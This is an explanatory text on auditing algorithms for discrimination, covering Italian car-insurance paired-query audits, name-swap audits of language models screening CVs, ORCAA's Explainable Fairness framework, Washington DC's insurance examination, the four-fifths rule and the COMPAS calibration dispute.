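| Laos | €56 | €78 | not tested | not tested |
| Morocco | not tested | not tested | €125 | €252 |
| China | not tested | not tested | €103 | €128 |

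In extreme cases in 2020, a driver born in Laos could pay €1,000 more than one born in Milan. Only about 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy, so no insurer could have had enough claims from Laotian drivers to calculate their risk. Fabris and colleagues think the surcharge probably came from somebody's judgement, perhaps an inadvertent one. The larger figures for foreign-born drivers in 2024 show that the practice had continued, but they don't prove that surcharges had grown, since the countries and the mix of invented drivers were different.

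Gender shows how an average can hide an effect. The median difference between women and men was zero in both audits. But in 2020, the average of the five cheapest quotes stayed within €5 only 39% of the time after switching the gender, compared with 89% after repeating an identical query. Some women were quoted more than the matching man and some less. Part of the reason was that companies appeared on some results pages and not others. In the 5% of pairs where the cheapest quote most favoured the man, the company that offered it was usually missing from the woman's page.

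A paired query on a comparison site tests the site and the insurers together. To separate them, Fabris and colleagues collected another 288 quotes directly from one insurer and found that gender and birthplace both affected those prices also. Four of the nine companies appeared to use neither, which makes it hard to argue that an insurer needs them.

An AlgorithmWatch reporter repeated the exercise with invented profiles, found four insurers whose prices varied with birthplace, and asked them why. Genertel, one of the two that replied, said that it did not use place of birth, and that a profile made from unreal data "is not reflected in the databases" and could affect the price in other ways. The reporter found this confusing, since IVASS also tests insurers with hypothetical profiles. The researchers answered that their profiles were plausible, and that by Genertel's reasoning, an insurer's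 quote would be invalid for any driver not yet in its database. Their argument is stronger, because that would include every new customer.

The second company, Mps, said that people who live away from their birthplace are a lower risk because they drive less and on quieter roads. That may be true, but it cannot explain the results in the table. Drivers born in Ghana or Laos always live away from their birthplace in these audits, so by this reasoning they should pay less than drivers born in Milan, who sometimes live there.

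Results elsewhere have been different. Byrne's *Pricing risk* gathered nearly 40,000 quotes from ten Irish insurers and found no gap between men and women. Within the same place, quotes also did not differ significantly between drivers whose names suggested different ethnicities. However, quotes were higher in more ethnically diverse places, which were among those with more crime and deprivation. Where a driver lives also matters a great deal in Italy. QuiFinanza's *Riforma Rc auto, stop alla differenza Nord-Sud* (2026) reported that parliament was debating in November 2026 whether to end the postcode's influence on premiums.

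### The same CV under different names

Employers now use language models to screen applicants, and auditors have returned to the CV experiments to test them. Even without a field for race, a model may respond to the race a name suggests. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models real American job postings and profiles of invented candidates, and asked them to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to call each candidate. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White.

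Only pairs with two different answers contribute to the gap. With GPT-3.5, released in 2023, only the White name got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black name did in 443. The difference, 510, is 2.12% of all pairs, so White names had a callback rate 2.12 percentage points higher. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four had no significant gap. The later models also tended to favour women.

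Gao and colleagues read this as a reversal between generations of models. The result for newer models is solid, but the only evidence for the older generation is GPT-3.5. The net gap also understates how much names mattered. Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, gave different answers within 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them, but most of these differences cancelled out. Some of the differences may be noise. Gao and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and treated the answers as fixed, but other researchers warn that answers can still vary at that setting. Including some identical pairs, like the controls in the Italian audit, would have shown whether they did.

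That warning comes from Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), whose paper *The Audit Decides the Verdict* found much smaller differences between demographic groups. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four. Of 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and other groups, none remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Applicants with Black names did get ratings 0.047 points higher than those with White names, which might be a small real effect. In the rankings, being listed first raised an applicant by about 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic difference.

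Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a large effect by mistake. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of the applications, those with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower. But the Black names in that subset had been on weaker applications. When they compared both groups of names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

Two other audits found gender effects in opposite directions. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a test of 2,976 pairs of Japanese CVs on five models. CVs with female names scored 0.162 points higher on average, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, although the effect for Llama 3.3 70B was not significant. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models play either an ordinary or a senior recruiter and estimate salaries for 2,484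 CVs. The estimates were between 0.98% and 2.82% higher for the male versions.

Those male and female versions differed in title and pronouns as well as name, and they described women as "empathetic" and men as "decisive". In a separate test on 300 CVs, Keita and colleagues kept the descriptive wording the same and changed only the name, title and pronouns. This raised the men's estimates in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior recruiter. Where they could detect the effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the full gap, and the difference in wording accounted for the rest.

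So the audits disagree partly because they tested different things. A model might favour women when choosing whom to call and men when estimating pay, and both results could be right. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten tests on ten models. Even on a single subject such as gender or age, the tests generally rank the models differently, so it is hard to say which model is worst. An employer should therefore test the exact task, wording and model it plans to use.

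An employer should also check the effects on individual candidates, because an audit that measures only an average gap could miss harm to some of them. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of CVs under different names. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language sometimes changed. When another model made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, these changes helped and hurt candidates about equally.

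### What a name carries

A paired query can switch only what the system receives. The toy scorer has no field for race, so an auditor can switch the district but not the applicant's race. If a system reads names, the auditor can switch the name to signal a different race, but research that Keita and colleagues cite shows that names also suggest education, income and citizenship, so this changes several things at once. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the source of the profiles that Vohra and Ravikiran used, warns that the racial signal in such names is confounded with social class.

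Names also suggest age. Sweeney describes research by Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt which found that Black and White American parents began to choose markedly different names only around the 1970s, so a distinctively Black name suggests someone born since then. If a model gives "Jamal" a lower score, an auditor can't tell from that pair alone whether it was responding to race, class or age. Using many names for each group helps to average out the oddities of any one name, but not an association that most of the group's names share.

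A model also doesn't always pick up the signal. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports large differences in how often models guessed that a user was Black from cues meant to indicate it. If the model missed the cue, finding no gap is little evidence that it treats groups equally. Two of the models also guessed "White" for nearly every user when there was no cue, so leaving the name off doesn't necessarily give a neutral comparison. A version without a name can still be informative. In tests described in *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model scored an underqualified CV lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name, which comparing only men with women would not have shown.

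Changing one input can produce a case that matches no real person. If an auditor changes a driver's age from 50 to 18 but leaves the 30 years of driving experience, the quote shows how the software behaves but harms no real customer. A model fitted to past data may also behave erratically on cases so far from that data. Dropping impossible combinations, as Fabris and colleagues did, deals with the clear cases. A regulator should still care about prices for rare combinations, because they affect people who need insurance, such as the few Laotian drivers in Milan.

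### Whether anyone can change only race or sex

A deeper objection is that "the same person, but of another race" or "but of the other sex" does not describe anything definite. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann make this argument in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), and Kohler-Hausmann has made a similar case about race in her own work. Their paper mainly criticises causal diagrams, but they think "most interpretations of the classic audit study" make the same mistake.

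The main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but the gap disappeared within departments, because more women applied to departments that were harder to get into. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws this as a diagram with one arrow from sex directly to admission and a second path that runs through the choice of department. He treats the direct arrow as discrimination. To measure it, one imagines having everyone apply to the same department and then switching their sex.

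This assumes that each arrow is a separate mechanism that one could change without disturbing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex works like this. In their view, being a woman is a social status, and the expectation that women will avoid mathematics is part of that status rather than a later effect of a bodily trait. They compare it to being Catholic. Sunday Mass and the authority of the Pope help to make Catholicism what it is, so it is unclear what it would mean to ask about the effect of being Catholic apart from them.

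Pearl and the philosopher Clark Glymour have argued that something can be a cause even if nobody can manipulate it. This doesn't quite answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that the change is ill-defined. An ill-defined change would be a problem even if it were easy to make.

A better reply is that an auditor only needs to change the system's input, not anybody's sex or race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves accept that one could tell a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but rejects papal infallibility, and see what the decision-maker does. Entering "Laos" instead of "Milan" as the birthplace is just as well defined. If the price rises, the insurer's software responds to that field, regardless of what being Laotian consists of, and the insurer has done what IVASS asked it not to do.

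The reply works less well for names, because the auditor has to decide what a name stands for. Suppose a model marks down "Jamal" only because it associates the name with poverty. Someone who thinks of race as a separate trait would call this a confounding factor and look for Black and White names that suggest the same income. For Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, an association with poverty may be part of what it means to be Black in America, so matching the names on income would remove some of the discrimination the auditor is looking for. More queries won't resolve that disagreement, but the auditor can report the results with and without matching and list the names used for each.

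An audit that changes one input can find no effect even when outcomes differ between groups. If Berkeley had used a scoring algorithm for its 1973 graduate admissions, an auditor could have switched "male" to "female" on thousands of applications, keeping the department the same on each, and found no change in any score. The university would still have admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women.

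## Comparing groups and deciding which differences are justified

The toy lender's districts, like Berkeley's departments, can produce a gap between groups even when group membership is not an input. Among applicants with one missed payment, 80% of the protected group (X) live in district B, compared with 20% of everyone else (Y).

| Applicants | Group X, average score | Group Y, average score | Gap |
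|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 23.1% | 23.1% | 0 |
| District B | 35.4% | 35.4% | 0 |
| Both districts | 33.0% | 25.6% | 7.4 points |

Two auditors can correctly calculate different gaps from the same scores if they disagree about whether the lender may fairly consider where people live. The auditor who thinks it may will compare applicants within each district and report a gap of zero, while the other will compare all applicants and report a gap of 7.4 points.

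### Explainable Fairness

The Ethical Matrix often turns up a worry that one group gets worse scores than another. ORCAA's slides *Explainable Fairness* (2022) set out a way to measure it. The starting point is that no group should do better than another on average unless there is a valid explanation. The auditor proceeds in five steps:

1. Choose an outcome, such as who gets a loan or how much they pay.
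2. Infer each person's group, if there is no record of it.
3. Measure the average outcome for each group. The difference is the raw gap.
4. Ask which other characteristics could account for the gap, and argue for each one.
5. Measure the gap again after accounting for the characteristics that survived the argument.

"Accounting for" a characteristic usually means adding it to a regression. The raw gap comes from fitting

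outcome = *c* + β₁ × group + ε

where *group* is 1 for members of group X and 0 for everybody else, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient β₁ is the difference between the two averages. The auditor then fits

outcome = *c* + β₁ × group + β₂ × factor + ε

and β₁ becomes the difference between members of the two groups who have the same value of the factor. For the toy lender's applicants with one missed payment, β₁ is 7.4 points in the first equation. With the district added, β₁ drops to zero and β₂ is 12.3.

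The software does the last step in a second, but justifying each factor can take months. A university might consider publications a fair reason to prefer a candidate, and a logging company might consider strength one. According to the ORCAA article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, researchers often skip this justification. In a Federal Reserve analysis of mortgage denials by race, they controlled for the loan amount, the applicant's credit score, and the ratios of debt to income and of loan to property value, treating all four as legitimate without explaining why. *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing* (O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel, 2024) presents the framework to legal readers.

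The choice of outcome matters just as much. For car insurance, the slides suggest the loss ratio, which is what an insurer pays out in claims divided by what it collects in premiums. A premium has to cover losses, expenses and profit, so

loss ratio = 1 − (expenses ÷ premium) − (profit ÷ premium)

When a group has a low loss ratio, more of each premium dollar goes towards the insurer's expenses or profit. Insurers might be able to defend a difference in expenses, but ORCAA doubts they could defend making more profit from one race than another. Comparing premiums instead shows which group pays more, regardless of what its members cost to insure. In Washington, DC, the two comparisons give opposite results.

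### The balancing test

Some factors predict losses and also carry information about race. ORCAA's example is the credit-based insurance score, a number that insurers derive from credit records. The slides propose to judge such a factor by a ratio:

ratio = *R*² from predicting the loss ratio with the factor ÷ *R*² from predicting the factor with race

*R*² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a regression on another explains, from 0 to 1. A factor would pass if the ratio was at least *x* and the denominator at most *y*. A further limit, *z*, applies to how well all the allowed factors together may predict race. ORCAA left others to choose the values of *x*, *y* and *z*.

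The toy lender's district is a useful test case, with default as the loss. If the scores are accurate, 35.4% of borrowers in district B and 23.1% in district A default. If groups X and Y are also the same size, district explains about 1.8% of the variation in default, and group explains 36% of the variation in district. The ratio of the first figure to the second is 0.05. Even a good factor explains little of the variation in a yes-or-no event like default, so this ratio is less damning than it looks, and *x* might have to be quite low.

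The numerator in the slides has a more serious flaw. If an insurer already charges exactly the right amount for a bad credit score, the loss ratio (losses divided by premium) will be the same at every credit score. The score then won't predict the loss ratio, so an accurately priced factor will fail the test. Losses themselves would be better in the numerator.

The insurance regulator in Washington, DC, the Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB), avoids this problem in its own wording. DISB's *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, the final report of an examination that ORCAA helped to carry out, gives three ways for a factor to qualify:

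- It has a "rational explanation", meaning a plausible story that an ordinary customer could follow about how it contributes to losses. Strict proof of causation isn't necessary.
- Nobody expects it to correlate strongly with race. DISB's example is gender.
- It passes a balancing test, because what it adds to estimates of how often drivers claim, or how much, outweighs its role as a proxy for race.

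Whether an audit should allow for a factor depends on the comparison being made. For example, an auditor measuring racial gaps can reasonably control for gender, even where insurers are not allowed to use it to set prices.

Hard braking would qualify by the first route. An insurers' association told Congress that it had studies connecting credit scores with hard braking and acceleration. DISB replied that using braking itself would be acceptable, but that an insurer using a proxy for braking should face a balancing test. DISB did not run such a test in the examination, which used only the first two routes.

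### Inferring race from names and addresses

Car insurers don't ask customers their race, so ORCAA estimated it with Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which combines evidence from a person's first name, surname and address, using US Census data for surnames and neighbourhoods.

A simplified example with two groups shows how the calculation works. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, so the odds that a person with that surname is Black are 1.5 to 1. If Black people are twice as likely as white people to live on the person's block, the odds double to 3 to 1. If the person's first name is three times as common among white people as among Black people, the odds fall to 1 to 1, or 50%. Multiplying the odds this way assumes that, within each race, names and addresses are unrelated.

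The method can be right on average but wrong about many individuals. If it gives a large number of people a 60% probability of being Black, about 60% of them should be Black. ORCAA labelled everybody with their most probable race, so all of those people would count as Black and about 40% of the labels would be wrong.

Wrong labels can shrink a gap or exaggerate it. If an auditor of the toy lender mislabels a random 10% of each group, the 7.4-point gap shrinks to 5.9, because each labelled group now contains some of the other. If the auditor instead uses only addresses and labels everyone in district B as group X, the measured gap grows to 12.3 points, because the label is now identical to the input that raises the score. BIFSG is somewhere in between because it uses both names and addresses. DC forbids insurers to set prices by territory, which reduces the risk of exaggeration but doesn't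 remove it, because address also correlates with wealth, and wealth with several discounts.

### Car insurance in Washington, DC

DISB required every company selling private car insurance in the District to submit data. The examination covered 2019 to 2021, and the main analysis used policies with one driver and one vehicle, which make up 64% of all policies and 54% of premiums. Geocoding matched about 94% of the addresses to a census block. When an address or name was unusable, ORCAA relied on the other available information.

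This was a records audit of the prices people paid. DISB did not send insurers invented drivers or ask for the structure or weights of their pricing models. An earlier DISB examination of some insurers' models had found no factor that would directly introduce bias, but it could not determine whether there was unintentional bias. The new audit could measure how much more one group paid across the whole market, but it could not show whether a particular driver would have paid less with a better credit score.

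| Inferred race | Average yearly premium | Relative to white drivers |
|---|---|---|
| White | $705 | 1.00 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | $722 | 1.02 |
| Hispanic | $849 | 1.20 |
| Black | $1,031 | 1.46 |

DISB concentrated on the $326 gap between Black and white drivers. To account for it, ORCAA fitted a series of regressions, starting with

premium = α + β₁ × API + β₂ × Black + β₃ × Hispanic + ε

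where API stands for Asian or Pacific Islander, and white drivers are the comparison group. Each later regression added another factor, and β₂ gave the remaining gap in dollars. After adding driver's age, driving record, payment type and vehicle age, the gap was $295. After adding marital status, coverage limits, policy year, whether the car was new, and earlier lapses in cover, it was $271. All the controls together accounted for only about a sixth of the original gap. Using the logarithm of the premium, which suits prices that insurers build by multiplying factors together, gave substantially the same results.

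A further regression, on 84,565 pairs of consecutive policy periods, tested whether claims could explain the rest. A claim in one period was associated with a premium about $30 higher in the next. Even if every Black driver had made one extra claim, that would explain only $30 of the $271. But this estimate covers only the rise at one renewal, and DISB could not see a driver's claims with previous insurers or a longer history, so it did not rule out claims as an explanation.

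The examination also compared premiums with losses, using the 237,595 policies from 2019 and 2020 where it could link the two. In this subset, Black drivers paid 1.44 times as much as white drivers, but their average losses were 2.38 times as high ($612 against $256). Their loss ratio, which is losses divided by premiums, was 0.60, compared with 0.36 for white drivers. By this measure, which ORCAA had suggested in 2022, Black drivers were getting the better deal. DISB chose premiums as the main outcome partly because customers notice the price and partly because the premium data were more complete.

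### What the gap means

DISB thinks the losses reflect drivers' circumstances, and says it has no evidence that Black and Hispanic drivers drive less safely. Wealthier drivers are more likely to have off-street parking and better roads, and they can pay for a dented bumper without making a claim. More driving infractions could reflect more enforcement. DISB thinks the remaining premium gap may come from factors it did not collect data on, such as credit-based insurance scores and discounts for homeowners. Drivers also need enough money up front to get a discount for paying a year in advance, and the average bill for Black drivers is $1,031.

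In *DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking Reveals Findings of Study* (2024), Commissioner Karima Woods said premiums should reflect "actual driving risk". The department proposed further research on claims and a balancing test for disputed factors.

The insurance industry drew the opposite conclusion. According to Carrier Management (2024), it quickly said the findings confirmed that prices were not based on race. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) said that insurers match rates to risk and that "even with flawed methodology" the study did not support a charge of unfair discrimination. NAMIC (2026) has since urged DISB to withdraw or substantially revise its proposed balancing test.

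These figures don't fully support either side. DISB had no data on how people drive, so its lack of evidence about driving means very little. An insurer also pays the same for a crash whether bad driving or a bad road caused it. The insurers are right that higher average losses are a strong reply to a complaint about higher average premiums, but averages can't show that insurers charged the right people. More than 80% of Black drivers made no claim in the period, and the data don't show whether the higher premiums fell mainly on those with the highest expected losses.

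A committee of the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) objected to a draft of the report because DISB had not defined harm. It argued that a higher average premium for one group is not in itself harm, legally or actuarially. It listed factors missing from the regressions, including deductibles, annual mileage and type of vehicle. It also warned against judging which groups are more profitable without checking that the premium and loss data match.

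The Academy's most useful criticism is that DISB did control for driving record, but too coarsely. ORCAA had to combine data from companies that coded driving histories differently, so it sorted drivers into three categories: a clean record, something minor or an at-fault accident, and something major or drink-driving. A driver with three at-fault accidents therefore counts the same as one with a single minor violation, although insurers typically add a surcharge for each accident or conviction. If Black drivers more often have several incidents, some of the $271 comes from differences in driving record that the regression missed.

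But auditors can't keep adding controls indefinitely. No insurer's rate plan uses race as an input, so controlling precisely for every input would eliminate any single insurer's gap, as DISB acknowledges. A gap of zero would then show only that insurers followed their own rate plans. The $271 is best understood as the gap that remains after controlling for one defensible list of factors, and it would change if the auditor chose a different list.

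### Colorado's missing test

Colorado set out to require insurers to make this kind of comparison. A 2021 law, SB 21-169, forbids them to discriminate unfairly by race, sex, disability and other characteristics, including through algorithms and outside data, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021). The law firm Mayer Brown writes that a bad outcome for a protected group meets the law's definition of unfair discrimination only if it exceeds its reasonable correlation with the insurance practice, including losses and costs.

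ORCAA helped with the next stage, a test for life insurance that the state circulated in 2023. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would have required insurers to infer race with BIFSG and run regressions on approvals and prices. They could control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. A difference in approval rates would trigger further tests if it was statistically significant (*p* below 0.05) and at least five percentage points. For prices, the second threshold was a rate 5% above the average for all policies.

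An insurer over the threshold would then fit two more regressions containing every variable, one with race added and one without. If the coefficient of any outside-data variable, such as a credit score, differed between the two, that variable would count as unfairly discriminatory under the draft.

This part of the draft would have worked badly. In the toy scorer, missed payments and district completely determine the log-odds, so adding group membership to a regression that already contains both changes neither coefficient. District would therefore pass, even though it causes the whole gap. A real insurer's prices won't fit a simple regression exactly, so adding race will usually shift the coefficients a little. The draft set no minimum for what counts as a difference, so a harmless variable could have failed because of a change in the third decimal place.

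Colorado has not adopted this test or any other. In October 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended its rules for life insurers to car and health insurers. Companies that use outside data must keep an inventory of their models, have their boards oversee them, and correct any unfair racial discrimination they detect through the state's quantitative testing requirements, which don't exist yet. The division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing their tests in their 2024 and 2025 reports, but not in later ones. In June 2026 the division waived the descriptions for all three kinds of insurer until it adopts a testing rule, as ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains.

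### The four-fifths rule

American employers have a much simpler threshold, the four-fifths rule, under which one group's selection rate differs substantially from another's if it is less than 80% as high. Among the toy lender's applicants with one missed payment, 20% of group X and 80% of group Y get a loan, so the lender would fail with a ratio of 0.25. Both of Alcarva's credit models would also fail. The employer who interviewed 24% of women and 30% of men would pass, since the ratio is exactly 0.80.

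The rule is easy to apply but can mislead. If a lender approves 92% of one group and 98% of another, the ratio of 0.94 passes easily, yet the first group is refused four times as often. If an employer picks two of ten women and three of ten men, the ratio is 0.67, but picking one more woman would have closed the gap. The rule also ignores allowed factors that could explain a difference, so auditors should investigate a failure before drawing a conclusion from it.

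In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) complain that machine-learning researchers have given the rule far too much weight. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), whose guidelines contain the rule, calls it "merely a rule of thumb". In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November to rescind the agency's interpretive portions of the guidelines, though this would not bind other agencies.

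### What lenders do

Banks have been testing for discrimination much longer than most industries. Fair-lending law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is when a neutral-looking practice produces a disparity that no business need justifies. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how lenders check for both.

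Lenders typically begin by reviewing a model's inputs. Some sort them into a red list of banned inputs, a yellow list of inputs that need more analysis, and a green list of inputs clearly connected to creditworthiness. Lenders then test the models that affect customers most, such as those for approving loans, for disparate impact. They calculate the ratio of groups' approval rates or the difference in their average scores. They usually infer race from surname and address, a practice that became standard after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a paper on it. One lawyer's institution instead compares each group's predicted default rate with its historical rate. The institution considers the fair-lending risk low if the model doesn't make the historical disparity worse.

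When a test finds a disparity, many lenders look for a less discriminatory model that performs about as well. Most participants described removing one input at a time and retraining. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Others accept no loss of performance. One participant recalled modellers arguing that a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure was meaningful. Another noted that firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, and asked why they could not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

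Lawyers' fear of disparate treatment complicates the search. Many lenders keep racial data away from the people who build the models, and some also withhold the test results. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another institution lets its modellers run an automatic bias check, but limits the number of runs so that they can't use it to work out customers' race.

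Black and colleagues found that every regulated institution in their interviews had a fair-lending team, and that regular inspections by regulators motivated those teams more than lawsuits did. This is considerable progress compared with other industries. But one lawyer's firm often skipped statistical tests on conventional credit models because it was confident it could justify the models, and executives could reject a fairer model as too expensive. Since lenders choose their own metrics, thresholds and acceptable losses, an outsider learns very little from a lender's claim that it tested for disparate impact. The interviews also left out small lenders, and interviewees may have described their employers' work too favorably.

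The pressure from inspections has weakened since the interviews. The CFPB has removed liability for disparate impact from its main fair-lending regulation, although courts have consistently found that the underlying statute still covers it.

### Is an explained difference fair?

Regulators, insurers and lenders all rely on some version of the same argument:

1. It is fair to treat people differently if they differ on something relevant to the decision.
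2. The allowed factors are relevant, and the records measure them fairly.
3. The audit compares people who really are alike on those factors.
4. If people who are alike get the same outcome on average, whatever their group, then the allowed factors fully justify the raw gap.

So a gap that disappears after controlling for the allowed factors is fair.

**Relevance.** Bad roads are relevant to the cost of insuring a driver, but the driver isn't responsible for them, and charging more because of them adds to a disadvantage that residents already have. Insurers can answer that somebody has to pay for the repairs, and that lowering one driver's price raises another's. DISB suggests subsidies or tax credits, which would help without distorting prices. Still, few people believe that relevance always justifies a price difference. DC bans pricing by territory and the EU bans pricing by gender, though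 both territory and gender can predict claims.

Chien and colleagues describe two legal principles behind the disagreement. Anti-classification forbids treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, so a race-blind formula with relevant inputs largely satisfies it. Anti-subordination opposes practices that keep a group disadvantaged, and using a relevant input can have that effect.

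The ORCAA article uses credit scores to challenge the premise of fair measurement. Mortgage payments have long counted towards FICO scores, the most familiar American credit scores, while rent payments began to count only in 2014, and only in some versions. Decades of redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, helped keep Black families renting. A lender could reply that it did not cause redlining and needs to know who will repay.

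That reply works if the score accurately measures a risk that past injustice created, though someone must still decide who should bear the consequences of that injustice. The reply doesn't work if the score omits evidence of reliability, as it may for a tenant like Mary Louis, who paid her rent on time for 16 years. In that case, the score needs better data.

An audit can treat different drivers as alike if it sorts driving records into only a few categories, as DC's did with three, or lacks data on factors such as mileage. This can leave a gap between groups that has a legitimate explanation, so an unexplained gap isn't proof of discrimination. It can also hide discrimination, if the auditor averages a penalty for young members of a group with a discount for older ones. Finer data and separate results for subgroups would help with both problems.

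**Equal outcomes for people who are alike.** This premise is weaker than it looks, because a scorer can satisfy it no matter how much weight it puts on a factor the auditor controls for. Suppose everybody lives in district A, and 60% of group X but only 20% of group Y have one missed payment. The rest have a clean record. With the toy scorer's weight of 0.8 for a missed payment, the average scores differ by 4.5 points. If the lender raises the weight to 2.0, the score for one missed payment rises from 23.1% to 50%, and the gap grows to 15.2 points. Yet if an auditor controls for missed payments, the gap is zero at both weights. To find out whether the lender penalizes a missed payment far more than the risk warrants, the auditor needs to know how many borrowers with a missed payment went on to default.

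## Checking scores against what later happened

To find out whether a score is right, an auditor needs outcome data, the records of what later happened to the people the lender scored. Queries can't provide this. An auditor could send the toy scorer a thousand invented applicants from district A with one missed payment and get 23.1% back each time, but invented applicants don't take out loans. If about 231 of every 1,000 real borrowers with that profile defaulted, the score was right on average. If only 120 did, the lender has been overstating their risk, even if it treated them all identically.

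A score is calibrated if about 30% of the people who get a score of 30% have the predicted outcome, and likewise for every other score. If a system gives labels such as "high risk" instead of probabilities, an auditor can still check whether people with the same label have the predicted outcome at the same rate in every group.

To check calibration, the auditor groups people by score and looks at how often each group had the outcome. Error rates require grouping people by outcome instead and looking at their scores. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not have the outcome but got a high-risk score. The false negative rate is the share of people who had the outcome but got a low-risk score.

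### A calibrated score with unequal errors

Suppose a court scores 1,000 defendants from each of two groups. In both groups, 60% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers reoffend, so a high score indicates the same risk in either group. Group A has 500 high scorers and 500 low scorers, while group B has 200 and 800.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers who reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| High scorers who don't | 200 | 80 |
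| Low scorers who reoffend | 100 | 160 |
| Low scorers who don't | 400 | 640 |
| False positive rate | 200/600 = 33% | 80/720 = 11% |
| False negative rate | 100/400 = 25% | 160/280 = 57% |

A member of group A who would not have reoffended is three times as likely to get a high score as a similar member of group B. The difference comes from the groups' base rates (the share of each group that reoffends), which are 40% for group A and 28% for group B.

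### The COMPAS dispute

A similar pattern was central to the argument over COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial because the county used the score mainly to decide whom to release. It then matched names and dates of birth to criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. In a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong.

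COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the maker, Northpointe, labels 1 to 4 as low risk. ProPublica treated scores above 4 as "higher risk". The table shows the results for Black and white defendants, with some percentages calculated from ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |
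| Rearrested, among those rated low risk | 35% | 29% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded from the last two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. Its defence was predictive parity, meaning that defendants rated higher risk went on to reoffend at about the same rate whatever their race. Anthony Flores, Christopher Lowenkamp and Kristin Bechtel reanalysed the same data and also found no evidence of predictive bias by race, according to Community Resources for Justice. In the table, Black defendants were rearrested slightly more often than white defendants with the same rating. ProPublica answered that the test might serve judges well but looks very different to a defendant whom it wrongly classifies as a future criminal.

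ProPublica made a mistake with the data, but it doesn't settle the dispute. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) explains that the two-year file included too many reoffenders because ProPublica didn't apply the same cut-off date to them as to everyone else. Correcting this lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also changes the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended, the figure Northpointe relied on. The false positive rate barely changes because it involves only people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate also changes little.

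### Why a score can't meet both standards

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the disparity in COMPAS's error rates was unavoidable as long as the tool had predictive parity. Write *p* for a group's base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of its high scorers who reoffend, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

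FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The formula comes from counting people. In a group of *N*, *pN* people reoffend, and *pN*(1 − FNR) of them have high scores. For each of these, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV high scorers who don't reoffend. The false positive rate is the total number of high scorers who don't reoffend divided by the number of people who don't reoffend, (1 − *p*)*N*. For group A in the example, this is (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.75, or 33%. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they can't also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless no reoffenders have high scores or all high scorers reoffend.

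A court could equalize the false positive rates by relabelling a random quarter of group B's low scorers as high, which would raise group B's rate to 33%, the same as group A's. But then only 40% of group B's high scorers would reoffend, compared with 60% of group A's, and the false negative rates would still differ, at 43% for group B and 25% for group A. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculated that giving Black defendants the same false positive rate and predictive value as white defendants would mean missing around 70% of Black reoffenders.

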